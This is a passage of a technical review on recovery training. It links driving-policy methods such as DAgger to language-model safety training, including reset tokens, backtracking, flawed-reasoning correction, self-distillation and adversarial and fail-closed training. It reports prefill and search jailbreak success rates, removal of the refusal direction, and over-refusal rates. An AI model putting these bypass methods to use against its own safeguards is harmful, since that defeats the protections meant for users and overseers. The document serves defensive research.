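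The training example can also include a transition sentence, between the harmful opening and the refusal, which says that the reply was going wrong. Zhang, Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues that trains models to "course-correct" after an unsafe response, and SafeRI's transition sentence serves a similar purpose. If models tend to continue whatever they have begun, such a sentence should make the refusal after it more likely. However, the model still has to produce the sentence's unlikely first words, and the user waits a little longer for the refusal. A team could test whether the sentence helps by training on the same states with and without it.

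In a safe partial answer, the model drops the harmful part of the request and helps with the rest. The training example pairs the harmful opening with the part of the answer that is safe to give. This avoids needlessly refusing a mostly legitimate request, but the examples take much more work to produce because someone has to decide which part of each request is safe. A mistake in that decision teaches the model to give harmful help in a careful tone.

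### Taking the text back

Reset training gives the model a way to discard what it has written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues built their examples from pairs of replies to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. They tried random openings of the unsafe reply until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged one to be unsafe. The example is then the request, that opening, the reset token and the safe reply. They wanted the model to reset as soon as the text became unsafe, but not before there was anything to detect. Training minimises

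−average of log p(reset token and safe reply | request, unsafe opening) − average of log p(safe reply | request),

so it never rewards writing the unsafe opening itself. When the model resets, the software hides the unsafe text from the user but leaves it in the model's input, which may help the model avoid the same mistake.

The models hardly changed when trained to copy these examples. The team then added *preference pairs*, each made up of a better and a worse reply. In one type, the better reply is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the worse is the full unsafe reply. In the other, the better reply is a safe reply, and the worse is the opening of that same reply followed by a reset and an unsafe reply. The table shows results on 1,033 harmful requests without any attack.

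| Model and training | Unsafe replies | Replies with a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no reset training | 10.8% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, reset examples | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reset examples and preference pairs | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, no reset training | 5.2% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, reset examples | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, reset examples and preference pairs | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The preference pairs accounted for the improvement, but they also led to many unnecessary resets. The second type of pair may be part of the cause, though this is an inference. In those pairs, the unnecessary reset always leads to an unsafe reply, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe reply without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention pairs in which both replies are safe, which would isolate the unnecessary reset, but they didn't try them.

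On these harmful requests, resetting cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this reduction and left safety about the same. The models almost never reset on other tests. On a ten-point test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The safety figures may somewhat overstate safety, because Llama Guard 2 selected the unsafe openings, filtered the safety data and judged the results.

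A full reset discards pages of good text when only one phrase is bad. *Backtracking for Safety* instead trains a model to go back to any point and replace only the part that breaks a rule, which also produces a kind of safe partial answer. To create the training data, one model generates questions and answers on various topics, and another labels violations by category. Developers can then make the model backtrack more readily for some categories than for others. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) points out that having to rewrite the problematic segment still slows the model down. It proposes one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

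### Correcting flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a deviation can begin there. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five DeepSeek reasoning models and had the other four continue from that text. The share of safe replies to harmful requests fell, with an average relative drop of 36.4%. For the largest model, it fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

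The team's remedy, RECAP, needs no written label. It supplies the beginning of the reasoning, lets the model finish the reasoning and the reply, and rewards a good reply. The supplied reasoning comes from a weakly trained model and leads towards compliance when the request is harmful, and comes from an overcautious model and leads towards refusal when the request is harmless. Training counts only the tokens after the supplied text, as Qi and colleagues counted only the refusal.

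The model attempts each request several times. The training signal for an attempt is

(its reward − the average reward of the group) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts recover and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two recoveries get a signal of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the two recoveries.

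Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They supplied flawed reasoning for half of the safety-related requests and none of the mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of safe, helpful or correct replies from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
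|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The XSTest row matters most for the choice of label. Ordinary training made the model safer but less helpful, while RECAP improved both. Much of this difference probably comes from including flawed starts for harmless requests. In a smaller experiment that used flawed starts only for harmful requests, increasing their share made the model less helpful on harmless ones. When both kinds of request can have flawed starts, the model can't succeed by refusing whenever the reasoning looks odd.

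The supplied reasoning also has to be wrong. Starting the model with sound reasoning made it less safe than supplying none, presumably because it could earn its reward by following the text. Flawed starts of up to 500 words worked well, but 700 words was too long, and the model also did worse when every harmful request came with a flawed start. It mattered much less which model wrote the flawed reasoning. For a Qwen3 model, reasoning from a small Llama model worked as well as reasoning from a Qwen model.

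When the team replaced all of the RECAP-trained model's reasoning with flawed text and made it reply at once, 98.1% of its replies were still safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had no chance to correct its reasoning, so RECAP must also have taught it to reply safely despite flawed reasoning.

The trained models write about as many tokens as before, with slightly longer reasoning on safety questions. Most of the extra computing happens during training, because generating several attempts for each request takes more computing than copying one prepared label. A developer who already uses reinforcement learning does most of that computing anyway.

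### One state, six labels

Suppose someone asks how to get into another person's email account, and the reply so far is "Sure. The first step is to [harmful step]." The invented labels below start from this point, except in the last row, where the harmful step is in the model's reasoning and the reply hasn't begun.

| Label | What the model should write next | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|
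| Fixed refusal | "I can't help with that." | The harmful step and a refusal |
| Refusal that names the change | "I shouldn't have started this answer. I can't help with getting into someone else's account." | The harmful step and an explained refusal |
| Safe partial answer | "If you're locked out of your own account, the provider's recovery page can help." | The harmful step and some legitimate help |
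| Full reset | The reset token, then "I can't help with getting into someone else's account." | Only the refusal |
| Partial backtrack | A token that goes back to the start of the harmful sentence, then advice on recovering one's own account | "Sure", followed by legitimate help |
| Corrected reasoning | "But this account belongs to someone else, so I should refuse," then a refusal | Only the refusal, if the service hides the reasoning |

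The reset and the backtrack work as shown only if the service holds the text back until the model has finished. The partial backtrack also keeps "Sure". Kwon found that an agreeable opening can itself lead a model to comply, so removing that word too would be safer. With RECAP, nobody would write the sentence in the last row. The model would have to produce a similar sentence itself, and the reward would reinforce it.

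### What a good label needs

**The model must be able to produce the recovery from the deviated state.** ChauffeurNet discarded fitted paths that bent too sharply for a car, and SimScale applies a similar filter. In text, any token can follow any other, but a recovery can still be so improbable that the model never produces it. This matters most when a reward replaces a written label. RECAP drops a request if every attempt fails, because there is then nothing to reinforce. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one recovery only about 15% of the time if the model recovers once in a hundred attempts, but 97% of the time if it recovers once in five. A written label can teach a rarer recovery, though Zhang, Chi and colleagues' models hardly ever used their reset token after being trained to copy examples of it.

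**The recovery should sound like the model.** SimScale's retrieved paths were easier to learn from a small amount of data, probably because they resembled the rest of the driving. Kim and colleagues' trouble with Qwen3 suggests the same is true of text. Developers can have the model write its own labels, as Qi and colleagues did. But familiar labels can be too narrow, as they were when SimScale's retrieved paths stopped helping.

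**The recovery has to be right for the request.** ALVINN's labels copied the driver's momentary mistakes, and PilotNet's led back to a path only roughly in the middle of the lane. For text, the larger danger is a refusal based on how the reply looks rather than on the purpose of the request. If the person in the example above had asked about their own account, "I can't help with that" would be the wrong label, even after the same opening words. Training sets therefore need some deviated states where the right recovery is to help, like RECAP's overcautious starts.

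**The recovery has to come in time.** DAVE-2 allowed two seconds to return to the lane. A chat model has to recover before the harmful text becomes useful to someone, which may take only a single sentence. But a model that learns to break off after a few innocent-looking words will also break off harmless replies, because those words give it little to judge by. The deadline is tightest when a service streams its replies.

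## Training on the model's own states and on an attacker's choices

There are two ways to find deviated states without choosing them by hand. One is to let the policy act by itself and train it on the states its mistakes lead to. The other is to have an attacker search for states where the policy fails.

### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to train a policy on its own states. It works in rounds:

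1. Record an expert doing the task and train a first policy to copy the recording.
2. Let the policy do the task, mistakes included, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

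In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. Without pooling the data from all rounds, a new policy could forget how to handle states that only earlier policies reached. In Super Mario Bros., a related method that replaced the policy each round without pooling was unstable.

The expert can also take some of the steps while the policy is acting. Early Mario policies spent so long stuck against the same obstacle that they filled the data with nearly identical states. When the expert took half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, Mario got slightly further, 3,030 units per stage compared with 2,980, in stages about 4,250 units long. Keeping the expert involved for much longer slowed learning.

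DAgger comes with a guarantee. Let ε be the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. For a task of T steps, after roughly T rounds, at least one of the trained policies has

error on its own states ≤ ε + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

Each round adds the states that the learner's current policy reaches. If the learner always picks the policy that best fits all the data so far, its average error over the rounds is nearly as low as that of the best fixed policy. At least one of its policies must do no worse than that average, so that policy has the low error on its own states that the linear error bound requires. But the guarantee is useful only if some policy fits the pooled data well, and the proof assumes a well-behaved loss, which large neural networks don't have.

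### Good plans, failed turns

*LaWanle* (Chinese slang for "utterly awful"), published in November 2026, shows how much a policy's own states matter for current driving models. The researchers had noticed that models with near-human scores on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, couldn't reliably make a 90-degree turn in a simulator.

NAVSIM scores the four-second plan a model makes from a recorded frame. Its second version adds views rendered near where the human driver was four seconds later. In both versions, the model's mistakes never affect what it sees next. On 2,406 samples selected because the driver turned by at least 30 degrees, four leading models planned the turn successfully 86% to 95% of the time. Many of these samples were easy. In about half, the car was already turning, and the models nearly always kept turning.

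The team then had six models drive 269 turns in AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators built from real recordings. On average they passed 36%, and the best result for any model in any simulator was 68%. Only four of the six had NAVSIM turn scores, but those four also averaged 36% in the simulators. The simulator test wasn't stricter, since a car could run a red light and still pass. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns.

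To find out why, the team tested each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. The same model often passed from one start and failed from another, although the two drives looked alike until the junction. The failing car's heading then drifted inside the junction, and the model corrected too little.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed, although the direction of rotation that caused failures differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. In the second, rotating each of the model's plans by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued three.

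### Learning from its own driving

The team then tried to teach a policy to turn. They started from openpilot's lane-keeping model, which wasn't designed for turns at junctions, and trained only 5% of its parameters, leaving its vision system unchanged.

The first stage used recordings of human driving. About a tenth of each training batch showed the scene from a position shifted off the driver's path, much like ChauffeurNet's perturbed examples. The pass rate on AlpaSim rose from 19% to 51%.

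The second stage was DAgger, in which the policy drove through 719 training scenes and a program with access to the map labelled each state it reached with a path back to the lane. After five rounds, the pass rate on AlpaSim reached 76%. The two stages together raised the pass rate from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the DAgger rounds used neither simulator.

DAgger's labels account for only part of the second-stage gain. The final training also ran for nearly twice as many steps, and it used unlabelled examples to penalise plans that left the road or came too close to other road users. The team added rules for the car's speed too. Removing the model's own labelled states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points in each simulator, whereas removing the speed rules made no clear difference to turns. On Odyssey, most of the second-stage gain came from the car reaching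 the junction more often.

### Fixing the push but not the turn

The policy still failed many turns because of small heading errors, so the team tried adding examples of recovery. They pushed the car off its line near and inside junctions, labelled the way back, and trained the policy for another 12,000 steps with these examples making up a quarter of each batch. They also trained a control policy for just as long without the new data.

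| Further training | Turns passed after a push (of 27) | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no new data | 14 | 60.2% | 52.0% |
| Recovery examples | 23 | 57.7% | 34.2% |
| Recovery examples, some with a shifted route | 21 | 62.2% | 43.6% |

The policy learned to undo the pushes, but it didn't get better at the turns it drove by itself in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM it got clearly worse.

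The retrained policy had learned to rely on its route input, a line showing where to go. This line was accurate during recovery training, so the policy could easily return to the lane by following it. When the team moved the line sideways by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. Odyssey's route line can be metres off the lane at corners. The retrained policy was tested on 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy drove without incident, and it managed two with Odyssey's line and 11 with an accurate one. Years earlier, PilotNet had learned a similar shortcut, using distortions in the shifted images to predict its label.

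Shifting the route line during recovery training, while still labelling the way to the true lane, removed this extra reliance. Turns also improved, but probably because the policies had trained for longer. Two versions of this training, each run from three different starting policies, passed 8 and 9 points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. But the control also improved with longer training, and none of the shifted-route versions clearly beat a control trained for as many steps.

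The policy had already trained on shifted positions and on its own mistakes, so the experiment tested only what further pushes added, not whether recovery examples are useful at all. ChauffeurNet started with neither kind of training, and perturbed examples helped it a great deal. The pushes inside junctions were small at first, up to 2 degrees, but later versions with pushes of up to 15 degrees didn't clearly beat the control either.

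The study has other limits. It trained a single model with its vision system frozen, and most of the further training experiments compared one run with one control. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, and 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes overlap with drives used in training, though the team found no sign that the overlap helped.

The result is less discouraging for refusal than it looks, although this is an inference. Pushing a car off course only simulates the car's own mistakes, so learning to correct for the push achieves little if the car doesn't also get better at the turn. But attackers do use prefills, so a chat model that learns only to recover from them still gains some protection, as long as it hasn't learned to rely on a cue that an attacker can remove.

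### DAgger for language-model agents

Agents that fix software also drift away from the states in their training examples. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* trains two student models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a larger coding model as the teacher. Each state is the full history of a task: the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their results.

At every turn, the software randomly chooses whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher also writes what it would do at each turn, no matter who acts, and the student learns to copy this. In the simpler version, the teacher takes over once and finishes the task.

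The researchers trained on 2,338 software problems and tested on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bugs. The table shows the share solved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation: student acts alone, teacher scores each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
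| Teacher finishes the task | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, student and teacher mixed by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger solved about 17 or 18 more problems than the best entry in the first four rows, a modest gain. The reinforcement-learning result isn't a fair comparison because that method trained on only 293 problems. Cloning accounts for most of the improvement over the original models.

Measurements on the students' own states help explain the difference. With cloning, the gap between the 4B student's predictions and the teacher's shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then grew to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Letting the student act alone from the start was inefficient, because a weak student soon reaches states with little to learn from. After about 3,000 training samples, a student trained this way solved 13% of a 100-problem subset, compared with 20%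 for DAgger. Mario getting stuck was much the same problem, and having the expert take some of the steps helped there too.

### A safer copy as the teacher

For refusal, a model can act as its own teacher. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, start with two identical copies of a reasoning model. One is the student. The other never changes, and it receives an extra instruction that makes it more likely to refuse harmful requests. Training then works as follows:

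1. The student writes a reply to a request, without seeing the extra instruction.
2. At each token, the teacher reads the request, its instruction and the student's reply so far, and predicts the next token.
3. Training moves the student's prediction closer to the teacher's.

For harmless requests, the teacher gets a different instruction that encourages it to help. In simplified form, the loss is

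average over the student's replies y of the sum over positions t of D(teacher's prediction given c, q and y<t, student's prediction given q and y<t),

where q is the request, c the teacher's instruction, y<t the reply before position t and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike Qi and colleagues' recovery training, this requires no prepared refusal. If the student starts a harmful answer, the teacher's prediction shows it what to write instead.

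The method depends on the teacher being safer than the student. Before any training, Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. They then trained three models with three of the instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a more effective instruction led to a safer student.

Self-distillation reduced harmful replies more on average than ThinkSafe, which also has the model write its own safe replies but then trains it to copy them. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful replies was 54% before training, 17% after ThinkSafe and 12% after self-distillation. Average over-refusal was 7% after self-distillation, compared with 10% after ThinkSafe, though for one model it rose from 5% to 12%. Scores on reasoning and programming tests averaged 3 points higher with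 self-distillation than with ThinkSafe.

The table shows two of the attacks they tried. In the search attack, another model keeps rewriting the request, using feedback on each attempt.

| Model | Prefill success: ThinkSafe | Prefill success: self-distillation | Search success: ThinkSafe | Search success: self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 2.3% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
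| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

Prefill attacks had succeeded 13% to 53% of the time before training, so self-distillation protected well against them without using any prefills. It did worse than ThinkSafe against the search attack for three of the five models.

A teacher also has to stay reliable when the student's reply goes wrong. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) points out that a teacher can correct replies it would be unlikely to write itself. However, *EOPSA* (2026) describes supervision collapsing in the later part of a student's reply, after which further training on that reply does harm. It therefore limits the length of replies and raises the limit as the teacher stays reliable for longer. One possible cause of the collapse is that the teacher is also a language model,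 so it tends to continue the harmful text it is reading. An expert driver rarely has this problem, because seeing the car off the road doesn't make the driver more likely to keep it there.

### A safe model rarely shows its weak points

Self-distillation may have protected against prefills partly because the original models were unsafe. They gave harmful replies 27% to 73% of the time, which gave the teacher many harmful openings to correct. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request provides few. None of these papers measures how quickly these openings become rare as a model refuses more, so what follows is an inference.

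Qi and colleagues' recovery training used about 1,280 harmful openings, counting repeats. If a model begins a harmful answer to one harmful request in 1,000, it would have to respond to about 1.3 million such requests to produce that many openings itself. These would be the openings the model is most likely to write, but an attacker could supply one it would never write.

Comparing full predictions, as Fu and colleagues do, helps only a little. If the student refuses, training can still make a harmful first word less likely, because the teacher's prediction covers every possible first word. But it doesn't teach the student what to write after a harmful first word, because the student never wrote one.

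In RECAP, the method from Peng and colleagues, the model continues each training attempt from a flawed start it didn't write, so it trains on both supplied states and its own. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that research of this kind has paid too little attention to which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from. A fixed set of flawed starts doesn't reflect how the model's own failures change as it becomes safer. DAgger collects new states in every round for the same reason.

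### Searching for the attacker's states

To cover an attacker's choices, developers can use adversarial training. In its general form, it tries to

minimise over θ the average over harmful requests x of [the largest harm that any allowed change to x can cause],

where θ is the model's parameters. Nobody can check every possible change, so, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, an attack that searches for a harmful variant of the request stands in for the inner step. Lyu and colleagues' search for the worst place to insert harmful text follows the same idea, but changes the reply instead.

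Searching over words is slow because the software has to try many replacements and run the model on each one. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster approach that changes the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token. These numbers vary continuously, so the software can calculate which small change would make a harmful reply more likely. The changed embeddings may not match any real word, but training the model to resist them can also protect against attacks written in ordinary text. The paper's own method gives more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model. A related method, latent adversarial training, makes similar changes to the model's activations, the numbers it computes at later stages.

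A stronger search for attacks doesn't help much if it always starts from the same few requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of the range of likely requests. To widen that coverage, they use a second model to generate more varied requests, then perturb the embeddings.

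### Learning to refuse with parts switched off

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, inject deviations into a model's internal activity instead of its text. Earlier research had found that refusal in many models depends heavily on one *direction* in that activity. The simplest estimate of this direction is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. When Coalson and Hong removed it from Llama3-8B, the model gave harmful replies 92% of the time. All six prompt attacks they studied also weakened the direction.

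Their training tries to give the model several independent ways to refuse:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway. On harmless requests, remove nothing and keep its predictions close to the original model's.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the version that resists attacks best in validation.

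If h is the model's activity at some point and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, step 2 replaces h with

h − QQᵀh.

This removes exactly the part of h that lies along those directions, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama3-8B raised its rate of harmful replies from 0% to only 1%. When training removed only the newest direction each time, the rate rose to 97% in the same test.

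They compared several kinds of training on five models and six prompt attacks. The last column shows how often the models answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, averaged here from the results reported for each model.

| Training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Recovery examples, as in Qi and colleagues | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Adversarial changes to embeddings | 4.5% | 46.4% |
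| Adversarial changes to activations | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6% | 79.6% |

The two best methods did not differ significantly in attack success, but fail-closed training caused much less over-refusal. It had an advantage on the over-refusal test because its training data included 200 other requests from the same collection.

The table also shows whether recovery examples cause this kind of over-refusal, which Qi and colleagues hadn't tested. On Llama3-8B, recovery examples cut attack success from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 26%. On Gemma2-9B they caused no over-refusal but gave little protection, with attacks still succeeding 39.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B did better on both measures. The amount of over-refusal that recovery examples cause therefore seems to vary a lot between models, though the test had only 50 harmless requests.

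Fail-closed training used no prefills, so prefill attacks tested whether its protection carried over. Coalson and Hong started replies with 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening. Average attack success across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, it was 5.5% or lower for three models but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama3-8B. Without Llama3-8B, the average after training would be about 6%.

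Yet Llama3-8B had resisted the prompt attacks better than any other model in the study, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. It had learned several ways to refuse at the start of a reply, but it still continued replies when an attacker had written the start. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training on prefills as well. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, the related methods ReFAT and ART made a model more vulnerable to prefill attacks.

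### Pooling the attacks

DAgger's guarantee suggests one way to combine these sources of states. It builds on results from online learning that hold even when an adversary chooses each round's examples. In principle, then, a developer could attack the current model in every round, label the states that the attacks reach, add them to the data from all earlier rounds and retrain. Some states would come from prefills and others from prompts that lead the model to write a harmful opening itself. Together they would make up for the shortage of harmful states in a safe model's own replies. This combination is an inference from the guarantee, which wouldn't strictly apply to a large neural network.

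Even in theory, the guarantee covers only the attacks used during training. A real attacker can study the finished model after training ends. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually defeat it, even when it had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks in its original tests.

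## Setting the loss and the data mix

Recovery training can go wrong even with well-chosen deviations and correct labels. The policy may learn to make the mistake as well as the correction. It may learn to recognize an accidental feature of the training examples that real deviations lack. Or it may recover well but lose some of its ordinary skill, which for a chat model includes answering harmless questions. Developers can limit these problems through the loss and the mix of examples.

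### Training on the correction and not the mistake

Codevilla and colleagues gave their driving policy side cameras like those of DAVE-2 but found it still wasn't robust enough. They therefore had software add a slowly changing error to a human driver's steering, so the car drifted and the driver had to correct it. In one recorded stretch, the car drifts to the right for about a second, the driver steers back over the next second and a half, and the car settles.

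The car obeys the sum of two signals:

steering the car receives = driver's steering + injected noise.

Suppose the driver holds the wheel straight while the software adds 0.2 to the right, on a scale where 1 is full lock, so the car leaves a good position. A moment later, the driver steers 0.3 to the left while the software still adds 0.1 to the right, so the car steers only 0.2 to the left. A policy trained on the car's combined steering would learn to leave the lane and then return too gently. Codevilla and colleagues trained only on the driver's steering, which is straight ahead and then 0.3 to the left. ChauffeurNet avoids this problem by putting the swerve in the car's past.

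Strong noise exhausted the driver, and only about 12 minutes of the two hours of simulated driving contained any noise. The team then compared policies trained with and without the noisy driving, both in the simulator and on a one-fifth-scale truck.

| Test | With noisy driving | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Trips completed, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Distance between infractions, new town | 1.18 km | 0.54 km |
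| Truck: human interventions per run | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| Truck: turns missed | 0% | 24.4% |

Losing a tenth of the data would hardly explain such a large drop, so the corrections must have mattered. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the noise would do as a label, because the team never trained on it.

### Which tokens count

In text, the mistake and the correction are part of the same reply. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes the standard practice for training on example replies, which is to compute the loss on every token of the assistant's response and *mask* everything before it. Masking a token removes it from the loss, but the model still reads it. On a recovery example, this default would train the model to produce the harmful opening, because the opening is part of the assistant's response. The loss has to start after the opening, where the correction begins.

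Take again the invented reply about getting into another person's email account, with the fixed refusal as its recovery label.

| Text, in order | Default mask | Recovery mask |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Masked | Masked |
| "Sure." | In the loss | Masked |
| "The first step is to" | In the loss | Masked |
| [harmful step] | In the loss | Masked |
| "I" | In the loss | In the loss |
| "can't" | In the loss | In the loss |
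| "help with that." | In the loss | In the loss |
| End of the reply | In the loss | In the loss |

If the model gives "Sure" a 2% chance of opening this reply, the loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Under the default mask, training would push hard to make "Sure" more likely, and the model would learn to begin the harmful answer and then apologise for it. The recovery mask applies the loss only to what comes after the harmful step, so training doesn't directly change the probability of "Sure".

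The same rule matters in reinforcement learning. In *Self-ReSET*, a monitor finds the first unsafe token in the model's own reasoning, and the software stores the reasoning up to that point. Later attempts continue from this stored reasoning, and the loss covers only the new tokens. If the loss also covered the stored tokens, every successful recovery would reinforce the unsafe reasoning too.

A deviation can also occur in an earlier turn. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that changes only the last turn and trains only on that turn. Earlier turns can therefore contain replies that break the rules, while the model learns to refuse further harmful requests.

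Diffusion language models fill gaps in a text in any order, so a refusal can't simply start after the harmful part. *A2D* (2025) hides random tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in each gap, so the harmful words are no longer training targets. On safe replies, the model learns to restore the original words.

### Rendering errors that reveal the answer

PilotNet's network learned to predict its label from distortions in the shifted images. Comma.ai, which develops openpilot, later had the same problem. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator that estimates the depth of each point in a real image, then redraws the scene from wherever the policy has steered the car. The new images contain flaws, such as badly filled gaps where an object had blocked the camera's view, or lighting that looks wrong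 at night. These flaws vary with the distance between the real and simulated camera positions, so they reveal how far the car has strayed. The policy used them to predict its next action, which Goff and colleagues call cheating.

PilotNet's engineers had changed the label so that the distortions no longer gave it away. Goff and colleagues instead limit how much the vision network can pass on to the part that steers. They add random noise to its output during training, which caps the information at about 700 bits per output. Each number in the output can carry at most

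½ × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits.

If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, each number can carry one bit, so 700 numbers would use up the whole allowance. The vision network also has to predict lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, which presumably leaves little room for the details of a rendering flaw.

The policy trained in this simulator passed all 24 lane-centring tests and all 20 lane-change tests in a conventional driving simulator, which draws its scenes from scratch. A policy trained only on recorded driving passed 5 of the lane-centring tests and 8 of the lane-change tests, although its error on recorded driving was slightly lower. The first policy evidently didn't need the flaws to drive. But Goff and colleagues report no policy trained without the noise, so how much the 700-bit limit contributed is unknown. They also trained a policy in a simulator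 that generates each frame with a learned video model. That policy did about as well as the first, passing 24 and 19.

### Could a model notice the splice?

A chat model could learn the same kind of shortcut from the point where one writer's text ends and another's begins. The rule "if someone else began this reply, refuse" would fit Qi and colleagues' training data perfectly, because their harmless requests come with whole answers. We can only infer whether a model would learn this rule, but two studies from 2026 show that some models can detect where the writer changes.

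G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read replies to the same 20 prompts and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own replies. The difference was clear in models with about 70 billion parameters and nearly absent in those with 2 billion. The base version of Llama didn't show it either. G. and Lindsey warn that this complicates the use of prefills in training, because a prefilled model is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave naturally.

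Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models recognise inserted text. They asked models about everyday preferences, such as independent versus blockbuster games, so that refusals of harmful content couldn't affect the result. Then they inserted text that argued for the option the model usually rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, with no false positives. In a separate test, hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also made some inserted messages recognisable.

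Recognising an insertion and resisting it were largely separate. When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, changing its style, Anthropic's models recognised it much more often but didn't consistently return to their usual answer more often. Whether they returned depended mainly on whether the insertion contradicted their preference. Recovery training might teach models to return to their usual answer when they recognise an insertion, but neither study trained a model on recovery examples to find out.

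A model that relied on the join would do very well in prefill tests, since an attacker's prefill also creates one, but it would fail when it had written the harmful opening itself. Qi and colleagues' sampling attack partly tests this, because the model writes its own opening. Recovery training still helped a great deal there, so their model had learned more than to notice a change of writer. Their harmful training text also came from a copy of the same model, which probably made the join less noticeable than text from elsewhere would have.

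Developers can weaken the cue further by including openings the model wrote itself, as *Self-ReSET* does, and by formatting every example the same way. Adding examples where the model should continue after a harmless join would also make the cue unreliable, much as shifting the route line did in *LaWanle*.

### Keeping the original driving skills

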